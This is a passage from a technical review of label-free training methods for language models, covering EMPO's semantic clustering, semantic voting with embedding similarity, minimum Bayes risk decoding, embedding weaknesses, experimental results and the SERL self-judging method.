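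Even so, looser matching does not always help. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that replacing exact matching with an entailment judge on two sets of short questions lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In a sample of 200 pairs the judge had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested where common judges fail. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. Sentence embeddings, by contrast, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact. The embeddings mostly captured the shared topic and wording, which is a concern for semantic voting because it relies on them.

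Hoche and colleagues then trained a judge that reads the question with each answer and places correct answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. With this judge, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. Training it required another model to mark answers against references, so a better judge may bring back some need for labels. The judge also correctly groups identical false answers together, so it cannot help when the majority is wrong.

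EMPO's clustering procedure introduces errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues define clusters by mutual entailment, but their algorithm checks each pair in only one direction. The prompt for General-Verifier presents the earlier answer as the ground truth and the new one as a student's answer. As in the original method, the algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. Suppose the first answer is "1998" and the next two are "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998". A lenient judge could match both dates with the year and put them in the same cluster, even though they contradict each other. If one of the full dates came first, the two dates would probably end up in separate clusters.

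Strict judges have trouble with the same kind of answer. Whether a date needs to include the day depends on the question. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, about the launch of a television service, the judge treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different in meaning, so semantic entropy wrongly marked the answer as unreliable.

### Judges that recognise some meanings better than others

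Average accuracy does not fully describe a judge, since a judge may recognise some meanings more reliably than others, for example because the answers expressing them are shorter. Yu and Liu (2026) analyse a model of such a judge in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*. The judge declares two answers equivalent with probability $q$ if their meanings differ, and with probability $q + \Delta w_c$ if both have meaning $c$, where $\Delta$ sets the judge's overall strength and $w_c$ varies with the meaning.

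They ask how weak the judge can become, as the number of answers $n$ grows, before the entropy is impossible to estimate reliably. They write $\Delta = n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker judge. With three meanings and equal sensitivities, estimation works for $\beta$ below 3/4. With almost any set of unequal sensitivities, the limit falls to 5/8, even if the uneven judge is at least as good as the even one on every meaning and its error rates are known exactly. Knowing the error rates is not enough to determine which meaning a particular answer has, so they cannot be used to correct individual verdicts.

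*Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to judges that confuse some pairs of meanings more often than others, as a real judge might with two similar diagnoses. For the general error patterns in the paper, the limit is either 2/3 or 5/8.

Both results are about estimating entropy with very weak judges and large numbers of answers, so they do not show how EMPO training will behave with 12 rollouts and a judge that is usually right. But they are a good reason to test judges separately on short and long answers, and on similar and dissimilar ones, before using their verdicts as rewards.

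### Texts that make more than one claim

Mutual entailment works best when an answer makes a single claim, because two paragraphs may agree on most points and differ on a few. To apply semantic entropy to biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model break each text into separate claims, write questions that those claims would answer, and answer the questions again, and then they compared the short answers. EMPO does not break answers into claims before comparing them.

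If a model wrote ten good replies to the patient with a three-week cough, few of them would entail each other. If each reply formed its own cluster, all ten would get a reward of 0.1 and an advantage of zero. Translation can cause the opposite problem. Ten good translations of "Es regnet in Strömen" mean the same thing, so a perfect judge would put them all in one cluster. Each would get a reward of 1 and again an advantage of zero, even if some translations read much better than others.

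EMPO learns most from questions whose answers fall into a few distinct groups. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless use it as a baseline on translation, where their own method measures how similar two answers are instead of deciding whether they are equivalent.

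## Semantic voting: how the method works

EMPO gives every response in a cluster the same reward. Semantic voting, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead ranks the responses within a cluster, and training favours the one most similar in meaning to the others.

### From 64 responses to one training pair

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on translation and on summaries of news and medical articles. For each source text, the procedure has five steps:

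1. The language model writes 64 responses at a temperature of 0.7 and puts each final answer in a box. A program discards responses that don't follow this format.
2. SimCSE, a sentence embedding model, turns each answer into a vector.
3. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups the vectors, and the program keeps only the largest cluster.
4. Each answer in this cluster gets a score based on its similarity to the other members.
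5. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred response, and the one with the lowest score becomes the dispreferred response.

DPO then trains the model on one such pair per source text. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(b)\rVert}$$

Here $e(a)$ is the embedding of answer $a$, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score of answer $a_j$ in the largest cluster $C$ is

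$$S(a_j)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\neq j}s(a_j,a_k)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. The sum leaves out the answer itself, so dividing by $|C|-1$ would give the exact average, but the ranking would be the same.

The score also has a simple geometric meaning. If every embedding has length 1 and $m$ is the average embedding of the cluster, the formula becomes

$$S(a_j)=e(a_j)\cdot m-\frac{1}{|C|}$$

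The winner is the answer whose embedding points closest to the average direction, and the loser is the one whose embedding points furthest from it.

HDBSCAN finds groups of embeddings that lie close together, separated by emptier regions. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave isolated answers out of every cluster. Jiang and colleagues required at least five answers per cluster. They added the clustering step because answers far from the rest can distort the vote, especially when the language model is weak.

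The dispreferred response also comes from the largest cluster, so outliers are never used as bad examples, whereas in ScPO they are. A correct translation in a small cluster therefore gets no direct penalty, whereas in TTRL it would, but an obvious mistake outside the largest cluster can't be used as a bad example either. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues excluded badly formatted responses so that training would concern meaning rather than format. The drawback of taking both responses from the same cluster is that they may be almost equally good, in which case the model learns little from the label.

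### Six translations of one sentence

The German idiom "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" literally means "I only understand train station", but people use it to say that they don't understand anything. Suppose a model produces the six translations below. The similarities are invented for illustration.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: I don't understand a thing. | – | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
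| B: I don't understand anything. | 0.95 | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: I can't make sense of any of it. | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D: It's all Greek to me. | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E: I only understand train station. | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 0.90 |
| F: All I understand is the station. | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 | – |

Exact matching finds six different answers with one vote each. With the minimum cluster size lowered to two for this small sample, clustering finds a group of four (A to D) and a group of two (E and F). Only the four remain in the vote:

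| Translation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.65) / 4 | 0.60 |
| B | (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.65) / 4 | 0.61 |
| C | (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60) / 4 | 0.56 |
| D | (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.60) / 4 | 0.48 |

B becomes the preferred response and D the dispreferred one. B is a sound translation, but D may be the best of the six because it translates an idiom with an idiom. Training would discourage D only because it is unusual.

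EMPO, by contrast, would give A to D an advantage of +0.71 and the two literal translations −1.41, so it would discourage the mistake but treat the four good translations alike. Semantic voting without the clustering step would also have discouraged the mistake, because F has the lowest average similarity across all six responses. Clustering makes the pair worse in this example, although it can help when outliers would otherwise affect which response wins.

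A weaker model might translate the idiom literally in most of its responses. The largest cluster would then contain the mistake, and both responses in the pair would come from that cluster.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Choosing the response most similar to the rest is a form of *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding. Researchers had applied MBR to speech recognition by 2000 and to translation by 2004, according to the history in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). The idea comes from decision theory. Instead of the most probable output, MBR picks the one with the highest expected utility:

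$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y'\in H}\;\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{y\in E}u(y',y)$$

$H$ is the set of candidates, and $E$ is a set of samples that stand in for the unknown correct output. The utility $u(y',y)$ measures how good candidate $y'$ would be if $y$ were correct.

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary majority voting is a special case of MBR, in which the utility is 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. If the utility is instead the cosine similarity of embeddings, and both $H$ and $E$ are the largest cluster, the formula selects semantic voting's preferred response. MBR also compares each response with itself, but this adds the same $1/|C|$ to every score.

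The use of embeddings also has a precedent. Bertsch and colleagues describe Post-Ensemble, which Kobayashi published in 2018. It collects outputs from several models and picks the one with the highest average embedding similarity to the others. Jiang and colleagues sample many responses from one model, apply the same rule within the largest cluster, and make training pairs from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

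More samples make the choice more reliable by the standard of the chosen utility, but they don't help with mistakes that this similarity measure overlooks. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, MBR approaches the best possible choice at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. At that rate, going from 16 samples to 64 would halve the remaining error.

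### Earlier training on MBR choices

MBR is slow because it needs many responses for every input, so researchers began to train translation models on its choices. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) trained models to imitate the winning translations. The work closest to semantic voting was *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023). They had a multilingual model, BLOOMZ, translate each sentence several times, and ranked the translations by their average similarity to one another. They computed the similarities with BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs from this ranking, without any human translations of the training sentences.

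On Chinese-to-English texts from a 2022 competition, training with eight translations per sentence raised the BLEURT score from 59.9 to 64.0. The original model needed MBR over 32 translations to reach the same score. The score on COMET, a learned measure not used in the training, rose from 74.6 to 77.2.

The gains depended on keeping the model close to its starting point. In tests with a related model, a weak DPO constraint ($\beta = 0.1$) raised BLEURT from 60.3 to 64.5 but lowered COMET from 77.0 to 71.3, and the translations became repetitive. With $\beta = 0.7$, BLEURT rose to 63.3 and COMET to 77.7. A model can learn to score higher on the similarity measure while translating worse. Yang and colleagues also warn that training could amplify undesirable habits if translations that share them score higher for being similar.

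General-purpose embeddings may not be good enough for this purpose. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared several utilities on AlpacaEval 2.0, choosing among 30 responses from each of five Llama models. Compared with greedy decoding, the embedding model SFR-Embedder lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, while ROUGE, which counts shared words, raised it by 1.3. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge that used the other responses as references, raised it by 3.6.

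Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models miss small differences between similar responses. But another embedding model, Nomic, gave a gain of 1.6 points on the two Llama models they tried it with, so the results depend a good deal on which embedding model is used.

They also used Prometheus to select DPO pairs over three rounds. The win rate of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 8.2% to 15.3% when Prometheus compared responses with one another, and to 12.8% when it graded each response separately.

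### Asking the model which response is most consistent

A language model can also look for agreement among its own responses. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues put eight responses into one prompt and asked the model that wrote them to pick the most consistent one. They used the chosen response as the final output and did not train on it.

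On GSM8K, this method was 90.2% accurate with Google's PaLM 2-L, almost the same as an ordinary majority vote (90.4%), and it needed no extractor. It also works on open-ended questions, where exact matching doesn't. On such questions about common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

The model can apply a different standard of agreement to each question. When the answers were lists of names, for example, it picked the list whose entries appeared most often in the others. A fixed embedding model measures similarity the same way for every question. But all the responses have to fit into one prompt, and the model has to keep track of them. With 16 responses, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the longer prompt and partly to the model's imperfect counting. Semantic voting embeds each response separately,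 so it can use 64 responses.

The most consistent response wasn't always the best. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of a government report rather than the most consistent one, word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-1) rose from 40.2 to 42.4.

### Typical is not the same as correct

The score in semantic voting measures how typical a response is. In the translation experiments, SimCSE receives the English translations but not the source sentence, so it cannot check whether they are faithful. A high score is evidence of quality only if good translations resemble one another more than bad ones do.

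It also matters which differences the embedding model picks up, and this depends on its training. Jiang and colleagues used the supervised version of SimCSE, which Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, trained on sentences written by people. Each example has a sentence $x_i$, a second sentence $x_i^+$ that must be true if the first is, and a third, $x_i^-$, that must be false. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,x_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j\left(e^{s(x_i,x_j^+)/\tau}+e^{s(x_i,x_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

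where the sum runs over all examples in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Training moves a sentence closer to the one it implies, and further from contradictions and unrelated sentences. A sentence can imply another that says less, however. "The train to Berlin leaves at noon" implies "The train leaves at noon", so SimCSE may give a high similarity to a translation that leaves something out.

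#### Negation

Training embedding models on contradictory sentences helps them distinguish a sentence from its negation. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 embedding models on pairs of sentences that differ by a word or a negation. Models trained without labelled pairs gave a sentence and its negation a high similarity, sometimes higher than for two sentences that differ only by a synonym. Further training on data like SimCSE's, which includes contradictions, greatly reduced this problem.

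More training data does not necessarily make a model more sensitive to negation. Chiang and colleagues found that models trained on over a billion pairs of many kinds were also insensitive to it, since contradictions and similar examples made up only 0.24% of the data. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with another embedding model, SONAR. Two long sentences that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

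#### Numbers and names

Many embedding models handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This test is harder than what semantic voting requires, because the embeddings must reflect that 20 is more than 15, whereas voting only needs them to differ between 20 and 5.

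*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) provides more direct evidence. They took 100 translations of each sentence and used COMET to choose the one most similar to the rest. In one case, the chosen translation gave 1980 as the year a musician left his band, instead of the source's 1970. They found several such cases in which most of the 100 translations had the correct number or name. About 4.5% of the numbers were wrong when they compared translations by shared words or characters, but 7.2% were wrong with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another.

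A vote by similarity can therefore mistakenly choose a minority answer. Suppose that a wrong year lowers a translation's similarity to the others by 0.01, while an unusual word order lowers it by 0.05. A smooth translation with the wrong year would then beat a clumsy one with the right year, even if no other translation contained the error. An exact vote on the year alone would have rejected the wrong year. COMET works differently from SimCSE, so the error rates may not carry over. But Hoche and colleagues found that embeddings gave high similarity to answers with different key facts, which suggests the same risk.

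Names can also have too much influence. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that embedding models seemed to give more weight to the names in a story than to its plot. All translations of a sentence should contain the same names, but many Russian names have several English spellings. A correct translation with a less common spelling could lose the vote for that reason alone.

### In what sense the method avoids self-evaluation

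Jiang and colleagues describe semantic voting as free of self-evaluation. The model in training never grades its own responses, and the score doesn't depend on the probabilities the model gives its tokens. SimCSE didn't write the responses, so it can't favour them as its own work. It also takes much less compute to run than a large judge.

The method still relies on an evaluator and human labels. Nobody has to label the translations or summaries, but SimCSE learned what counts as similar from sentences that people wrote for that purpose. The evaluator can also be biased. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, choosing by embedding similarity generally favoured longer responses.

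Jiang and colleagues build all the pairs before DPO begins, so the language model can't search during training for new texts that SimCSE overrates. It can still learn any bias already in the pairs.

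## Semantic voting: what the experiments show

Jiang and colleagues tested semantic voting on six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama family (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three from Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The models translated German, French, Russian and Spanish into English. They also summarised news from CNN and the Daily Mail, and medical texts from PubMed. As in TTRL, each model trained on the unlabelled test texts.

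Two rival methods also built DPO pairs from the model's own responses. In self-judging, the model graded its responses on the five-point scale of Yuan and colleagues, and the responses with the highest and lowest grades formed the pair. *Entropy minimisation* ranked responses by the model's certainty, measured as the average log-probability of their tokens, and paired the highest, as the preferred response, with the lowest. All three methods used the same training settings.

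The experiments used four metrics, each multiplied by 100 here:

- BLEU counts the short sequences of words that a translation shares with a human reference.
- n-MQM comes from MetricX-24, a model that predicts how serious a translation's errors are without seeing a reference. An error score of 4 becomes 1/(1 + 4), or 20, so higher is better.
- ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a summary and a reference have in the same order.
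- BLEURT is a learned estimate of how well a text matches a reference.

### Small gains and few disasters

The table gives BLEU scores for German.

| | Before training | Semantic voting | Entropy minimisation | Self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 16.12 | 18.04 | 18.21 | 3.45 |
| Qwen-3B | 17.64 | 20.44 | 19.32 | 18.62 |
| Qwen-7B | 16.42 | 20.19 | 7.32 | 18.34 |
| Llama-1B | 2.91 | 5.28 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
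| Llama-3B | 6.35 | 8.71 | 10.52 | 4.78 |
| Llama-8B | 20.22 | 20.76 | 0 | 20.83 |

Semantic voting improved all six models. Each rival method slightly outperformed it on some models but made others much worse. Entropy minimisation reduced Llama-8B's score to zero, and self-judging cut Qwen-1.5B's by more than three quarters.

Semantic voting raised 64 of the 66 scores in Jiang and colleagues' main results and left one unchanged. The other, ROUGE-L for Llama-3B on PubMed, fell from 27.77 to 27.67, so their claim that semantic voting beats the original model in all settings is almost true. They left out three cases where a Qwen model produced no valid summaries before training.

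Semantic voting scored higher than self-judging in 61 of the 66 comparisons and higher than entropy minimisation in 45. Of the 21 comparisons in which entropy minimisation scored higher, 11 were on Llama-3B. On that model, entropy minimisation raised average BLEU over the four languages from 7.1 to 12.0, while semantic voting raised it only to 9.1.

Many of the gains are small. Llama-8B gained about half a BLEU point on average, and its ROUGE-L on news went from 20.68 to 20.72. Each setting has one score with no margin of error, so a single difference this small means little. Chance is a less likely explanation for 64 improvements, even though the scores come in pairs that measure the same texts.

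The stronger result is that semantic voting never did serious harm. On news, by contrast, self-judging cut Llama-8B's ROUGE-L from 20.68 to 0.08, and entropy minimisation cut Qwen-1.5B's from 13.50 to 1.63. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to semantic voting not relying on self-evaluation. The clustering step may also have helped, because it removes odd responses before the vote, and the rival methods chose their pairs without it. The self-judging results are also weak evidence about larger judges, such as the 70-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues used.

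### Answers that never reached the box

Some of the improvement may come from models completing more answers in the required format, rather than from better translations or summaries. Before training, Llama-3B scored 7.2 ROUGE-L on news, while the much smaller Llama-1B scored 16.9. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at summarising, so it probably left many answers outside the required box or reached the 512-token limit before finishing. If a missing answer counts as zero, a model can raise its average without writing better summaries.

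This could explain why entropy minimisation did so well on Llama-3B, where it raised the news score to 20.7, about the level of Llama-8B. It could also explain why semantic voting and entropy minimisation produced similar gains in French, although they choose responses by quite different criteria. Semantic voting raised Qwen-1.5B's BLEU by 6.7 points, and entropy minimisation raised it by 6.1.

One experiment suggests how much formatting can matter. Semantic voting normally ignores badly formatted responses, but Jiang and colleagues tried using them as the dispreferred half of the pairs. Llama-1B's average BLEU was 3.6 before training, 5.1 with ordinary semantic voting and 6.9 with the badly formatted responses, so learning the format added more for this model than the vote had. Qwen-1.5B, which already followed the format fairly reliably, dropped from 18.4 to 15.7, perhaps because the new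 pairs taught it about formatting instead of meaning.

Both responses in an ordinary pair are well formatted, which should limit this effect. But training can still change how often a model finishes its answer, and the average scores do not separate this change from an improvement in content.

### What the time saving leaves out

Semantic voting took between 0.1% and 5% of the time that competing methods needed to build their pairs. SimCSE is small, and the computation it needs does not grow with the size of the model being trained, so semantic voting saves the most time with large models.

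That figure covers only building the pairs. Every method also requires sampling the responses and training the model. Suppose sampling and training take ten hours and grading the responses takes another five. Replacing the grading with a step that takes 5% as long would cut the total by about a third, from 15 hours to 10.25.

The comparison with entropy minimisation may also overstate the difference. The model computes the probability of every token as it writes, so a program could save the probabilities during sampling and average them afterwards with almost no extra computation. Self-judging has no such shortcut, because the model must read each response again and write a judgement.

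### Training on reversed pairs

Because random rewards can improve some models, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the labels mattered. They swapped the preferred and dispreferred response in every pair and trained again. Models trained on the reversed pairs always did worse than those trained on the normal pairs, and nearly always worse than before training. The damage tended to be greatest where normal training had helped most.

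This rules out that DPO on the model's own responses helps regardless of which response is labelled as better, but it does not show that the whole gain comes from the vote. Suppose any such training added 1 BLEU point, for example by making answers more complete, and the vote's labels added 2 more, or subtracted 2 when reversed. Normal pairs would then gain 3 points and reversed pairs would lose 1, even though a third of the normal gain had nothing to do with the vote. Training on randomly ordered pairs would have measured that third directly.

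A second check compared the vote's ranking of responses with a ranking by MetricX. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.10 and 0.24 on the two models tested, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. For random rankings, it was below 0.02. If there are no ties, the vote and MetricX agreed on 55% to 62% of response pairs, calculated as $(1+\tau)/2$.

The vote is therefore a real but weak signal of quality. Training uses only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses, which are easier to tell apart than responses ranked next to each other, so the training labels are probably right more often than these percentages suggest.

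### Clusters and embeddings matter most for weak models

Two experiments separated the clustering from the vote. In the first, Jiang and colleagues dropped the vote, taking the preferred response from the largest cluster and the dispreferred one from the smallest. Performance fell clearly on both models they tested. Cluster membership alone was evidently not enough for DPO.

In the second, they kept the vote but skipped the clustering. Llama-1B got worse, while Qwen-1.5B stayed about the same or improved slightly. The researchers think this is because Llama-1B writes more off-topic responses.

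The choice of embedding model followed the same pattern. With Qwen-1.5B, four embedding models each raised average BLEU from 15.1 to between 17.8 and 18.5. With Llama-1B, SimCSE raised it from 3.6 to 5.1, but it was 3.5 with DeBERTa-v3. Without reference translations, a user could not directly tell that DeBERTa was the wrong choice.

The clustering algorithm mattered less. OPTICS, a relative of HDBSCAN, gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues report that a third algorithm, Mean Shift, still improved Llama-1B, but only the model's BLEU score rose, from 3.60 to 3.85. Its average n-MQM score across the four languages fell slightly, from 8.90 before training to 8.80.

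Sampling settings had a larger effect. Results fluctuated more with 16 responses per text than with larger samples, and temperatures above 1 could make the responses too incoherent to form clusters. The researchers recommend at least 32 responses and a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. They tested these settings on the German texts, which were also part of the main evaluation.

### Graded scores and discrete rewards

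Semantic voting scores every response, so its scores can also serve as rewards in GRPO. Jiang and colleagues tried this on the four translation sets and compared it with EMPO and with a reward for low entropy. Semantic voting was competitive on average, but its results and those of the entropy reward varied noticeably from run to run, while EMPO's were much steadier.

They attribute the difference to the form of the reward. If 16 responses all have different scores, the reward ranks 120 pairs, and a noisy score will get many of them wrong. EMPO gives the same reward to every response in a cluster, so it makes fewer distinctions. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the similarity scores with grades, from 5 for the top fifth of responses down to 1 for the bottom fifth, and the fluctuations became much smaller.

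Earlier work with DPO supports the view that fine distinctions are unreliable. When Yang and colleagues trained on only the best and the worst of 32 translations per sentence, BLEURT rose from 59.6 to 63.9. Training on every pair of neighbours in the ranking used 31 times as many pairs but raised BLEURT only to 60.4.

The five grades also keep a single strange response from dominating the update, which may explain some of the steadiness. Suppose nine of ten responses have a similarity score of 0.80 and one has 0.30. GRPO would give the outlier an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33. With two responses in each of the five grades, the lowest advantage is −1.41. EMPO may have been steady partly because it gave the model less to learn from, since every advantage is zero when all translations of a sentence fall into one cluster.

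In mathematics, by contrast, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports more stable training when the reward reflects the whole distribution of answers than when it depends on a single majority label. Those rewards are based on how often answers occur, while a semantic score can depend on tiny differences between embeddings. Graded rewards are useful if the differences between grades are informative, which may not be the case for 64 near-identical translations.

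### New texts and lost variety

The gains extended beyond the training texts. Jiang and colleagues used translation sets from 2014 and 2019 to test the models trained on each language. Qwen-1.5B's average BLEU rose from 18.6 to 20.9 and Llama-1B's from 7.3 to 8.2, though Llama-1B got worse on French. In a separate test with a multilingual embedding model, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B translated from English into the other four languages, and all 16 scores improved. The researchers also report general improvements on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, which is some evidence of gains beyond translation and summarisation.

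Training also made Qwen-7B's output less varied. The spread of its responses in the embedding space shrank by 11% to 21%, depending on the task. The variety of words hardly changed, so the model mostly lost variety in how it expressed the whole text. This is expected from a method that always ranks the response nearest the centre highest.

BLEU, ROUGE-L and BLEURT are poorly suited to detecting any harm from this loss because they compare a text with one human version, and an ordinary phrasing is more likely to match that version than an inventive one. A model could score higher because it stopped translating "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" as "It's all Greek to me". MetricX scores also rose, and MetricX avoids part of the problem because it doesn't need a human version. But it is still automatic and may give conventional wording higher scores, so a blind comparison by human translators would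 be better evidence.

Jiang and colleagues do not think the lost variety is a serious problem in practice, because people rarely train models on their own output for several rounds and a higher temperature can restore variety. But TTRL takes a new vote at every step, and Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with a judge that compared responses with one another. Each round used 3,000 new prompts and 12 responses per prompt from the latest model. Raising the temperature above 1 also causes problems with clustering.

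The main experiments built the pairs once and trained on them for four epochs, so they cannot show whether semantic voting would eventually collapse if the updated model kept producing new votes. Majority voting does collapse in long runs. Semantic voting could too in principle, because a model that wrote the same bland sentence for every text would get perfect similarity scores.

### Later tests of the same idea

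The closest later experiment uses a similar reward in a different training method. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B translate from English into Japanese, Chinese and German, and summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. Their method, C-GRPO, rewards each response for its average similarity to the others, measured by BLEURT instead of SimCSE, and has no clustering step. A variant, C-Dr. GRPO, does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

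This design adds test texts that the model did not train on and a run with random rewards, both of which the main experiments by Jiang and colleagues lacked. The translation results below are COMET scores averaged over both models and three languages; COMET was not used in training. The summary scores are a version of ROUGE-L, averaged over three runs.

| | Translation | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
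|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.616 | 0.362 | 0.231 |
| Random rewards | 0.638 | 0.329 | 0.226 |
| Self-judging | 0.714 | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| C-GRPO | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.247 |
| C-Dr. GRPO | 0.748 | 0.416 | 0.232 |

Random rewards produced about a fifth of C-GRPO's gain in translation and made the summaries worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from the agreement between responses. Training on human references did better than C-GRPO in translation, averaging 0.787.

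Self-judging nearly matched C-GRPO in translation, but only with the right prompt. With another published judging prompt, its score fell below 0.47, well under that of the untrained models. Voting by similarity needs no judging prompt, although it depends on the similarity measure.

The results with C-Dr. GRPO may also help explain the unsteady runs with semantic voting. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group whose scores differ by 0.01 as much influence as one whose scores differ by 0.3. Without the division, groups of near-identical translations have little effect on the model. The translation score was also higher without it.

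On XSum, C-GRPO made Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters worse but improved most larger ones. BLEURT was trained on human ratings of text quality, so good results with it do not guarantee good results with a general-purpose embedding model.

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) did use general-purpose embeddings, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only to choose among finished responses. Its method clusters the responses and picks the one nearest the centre of the largest cluster. On the news dataset that Jiang and colleagues used, it scored only about one ROUGE-1 point higher than a random choice, but it gained up to 4 points on programming problems and up to 17 on MATH-500.

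A typical news summary is thus only slightly better than any other summary by the same model. This makes the choice of content a less likely explanation for the largest gain Jiang and colleagues found on news, where Qwen-7B's BLEURT score rose from 33.9 to 42.6. The evidence is not conclusive, because training can improve summaries more than selection does. In the XSum experiment, choosing the most typical of Llama's summaries raised the score by only 0.003, while training with C-GRPO raised it by 0.048.

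Ontalvilla and colleagues also found that clustering added little. On MATH-500, picking the response nearest the centre of all responses worked almost as well as clustering. Picking the one furthest from the centre reduced accuracy by nearly 20 points with large samples. This supports using the least typical response as a bad example, at least in mathematics.

Other researchers have compared their methods with votes that don't use embeddings. On open-ended questions, *SARL* (2026) uses EMPO as its label-free baseline. *SERPO* (2026) has a frozen copy of the model reduce each response to one short recommendation, then groups the recommendations by the words they share.

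The clearest warning comes from image recognition. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) trained two image-reading models to name what a picture showed, without a list of options, and rewarded agreement between responses. Training lowered accuracy on five of six test sets for one model and on all six for the other. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 responses dropped from 61.5% to 36.6%. The responses often agreed on a wrong name, and training made that name more common. Most of these language models have far fewer chances to agree on a serious mistake when they translate German, French, Russian or Spanish into English.

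## Self-judging rebuilt for open-ended tasks: SERL and SERPO

Semantic voting avoids the weaknesses of a self-judge by removing it, but then rewards typical responses. SERL and SERPO instead keep the judge and try to make its grades more reliable. SERL (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning) has a model compare its responses in pairs and trains it to judge them consistently. SERPO (Self-Evolving Rubric Policy Optimization) uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a copy of the model writes for each question.

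### SERL: counting wins

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) starts from the idea that comparing two responses is easier than scoring one. The model writes four responses to each prompt and judges each of the six possible pairs four times. A response's reward depends on how many of these 24 judgements it wins. If responses A, B, C and D win 9, 7, 5 and 3, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

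A win counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and it counts for more if the winner is shorter. The average summary stayed at around 600 tokens with this rule, but grew past 1,000 within a few iterations when the researchers removed it.

Each judgement also gets a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 if the two responses are tied. In the example, a judgement that preferred C to B would get −1. GRPO trains the same model on both kinds of reward, so the model learns to write and to judge at the same time.

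The second reward applies majority voting to judgements, and it has the same weakness as majority voting on answers. A judge that always preferred the more ornate of two stories would be perfectly consistent and earn the full reward, even if readers liked the plainer one. The average reward for judgements rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training, which Ou and colleagues equate with 80% accuracy in "global consistency", but this measures agreement with the judge's own ranking rather than with people's preferences.

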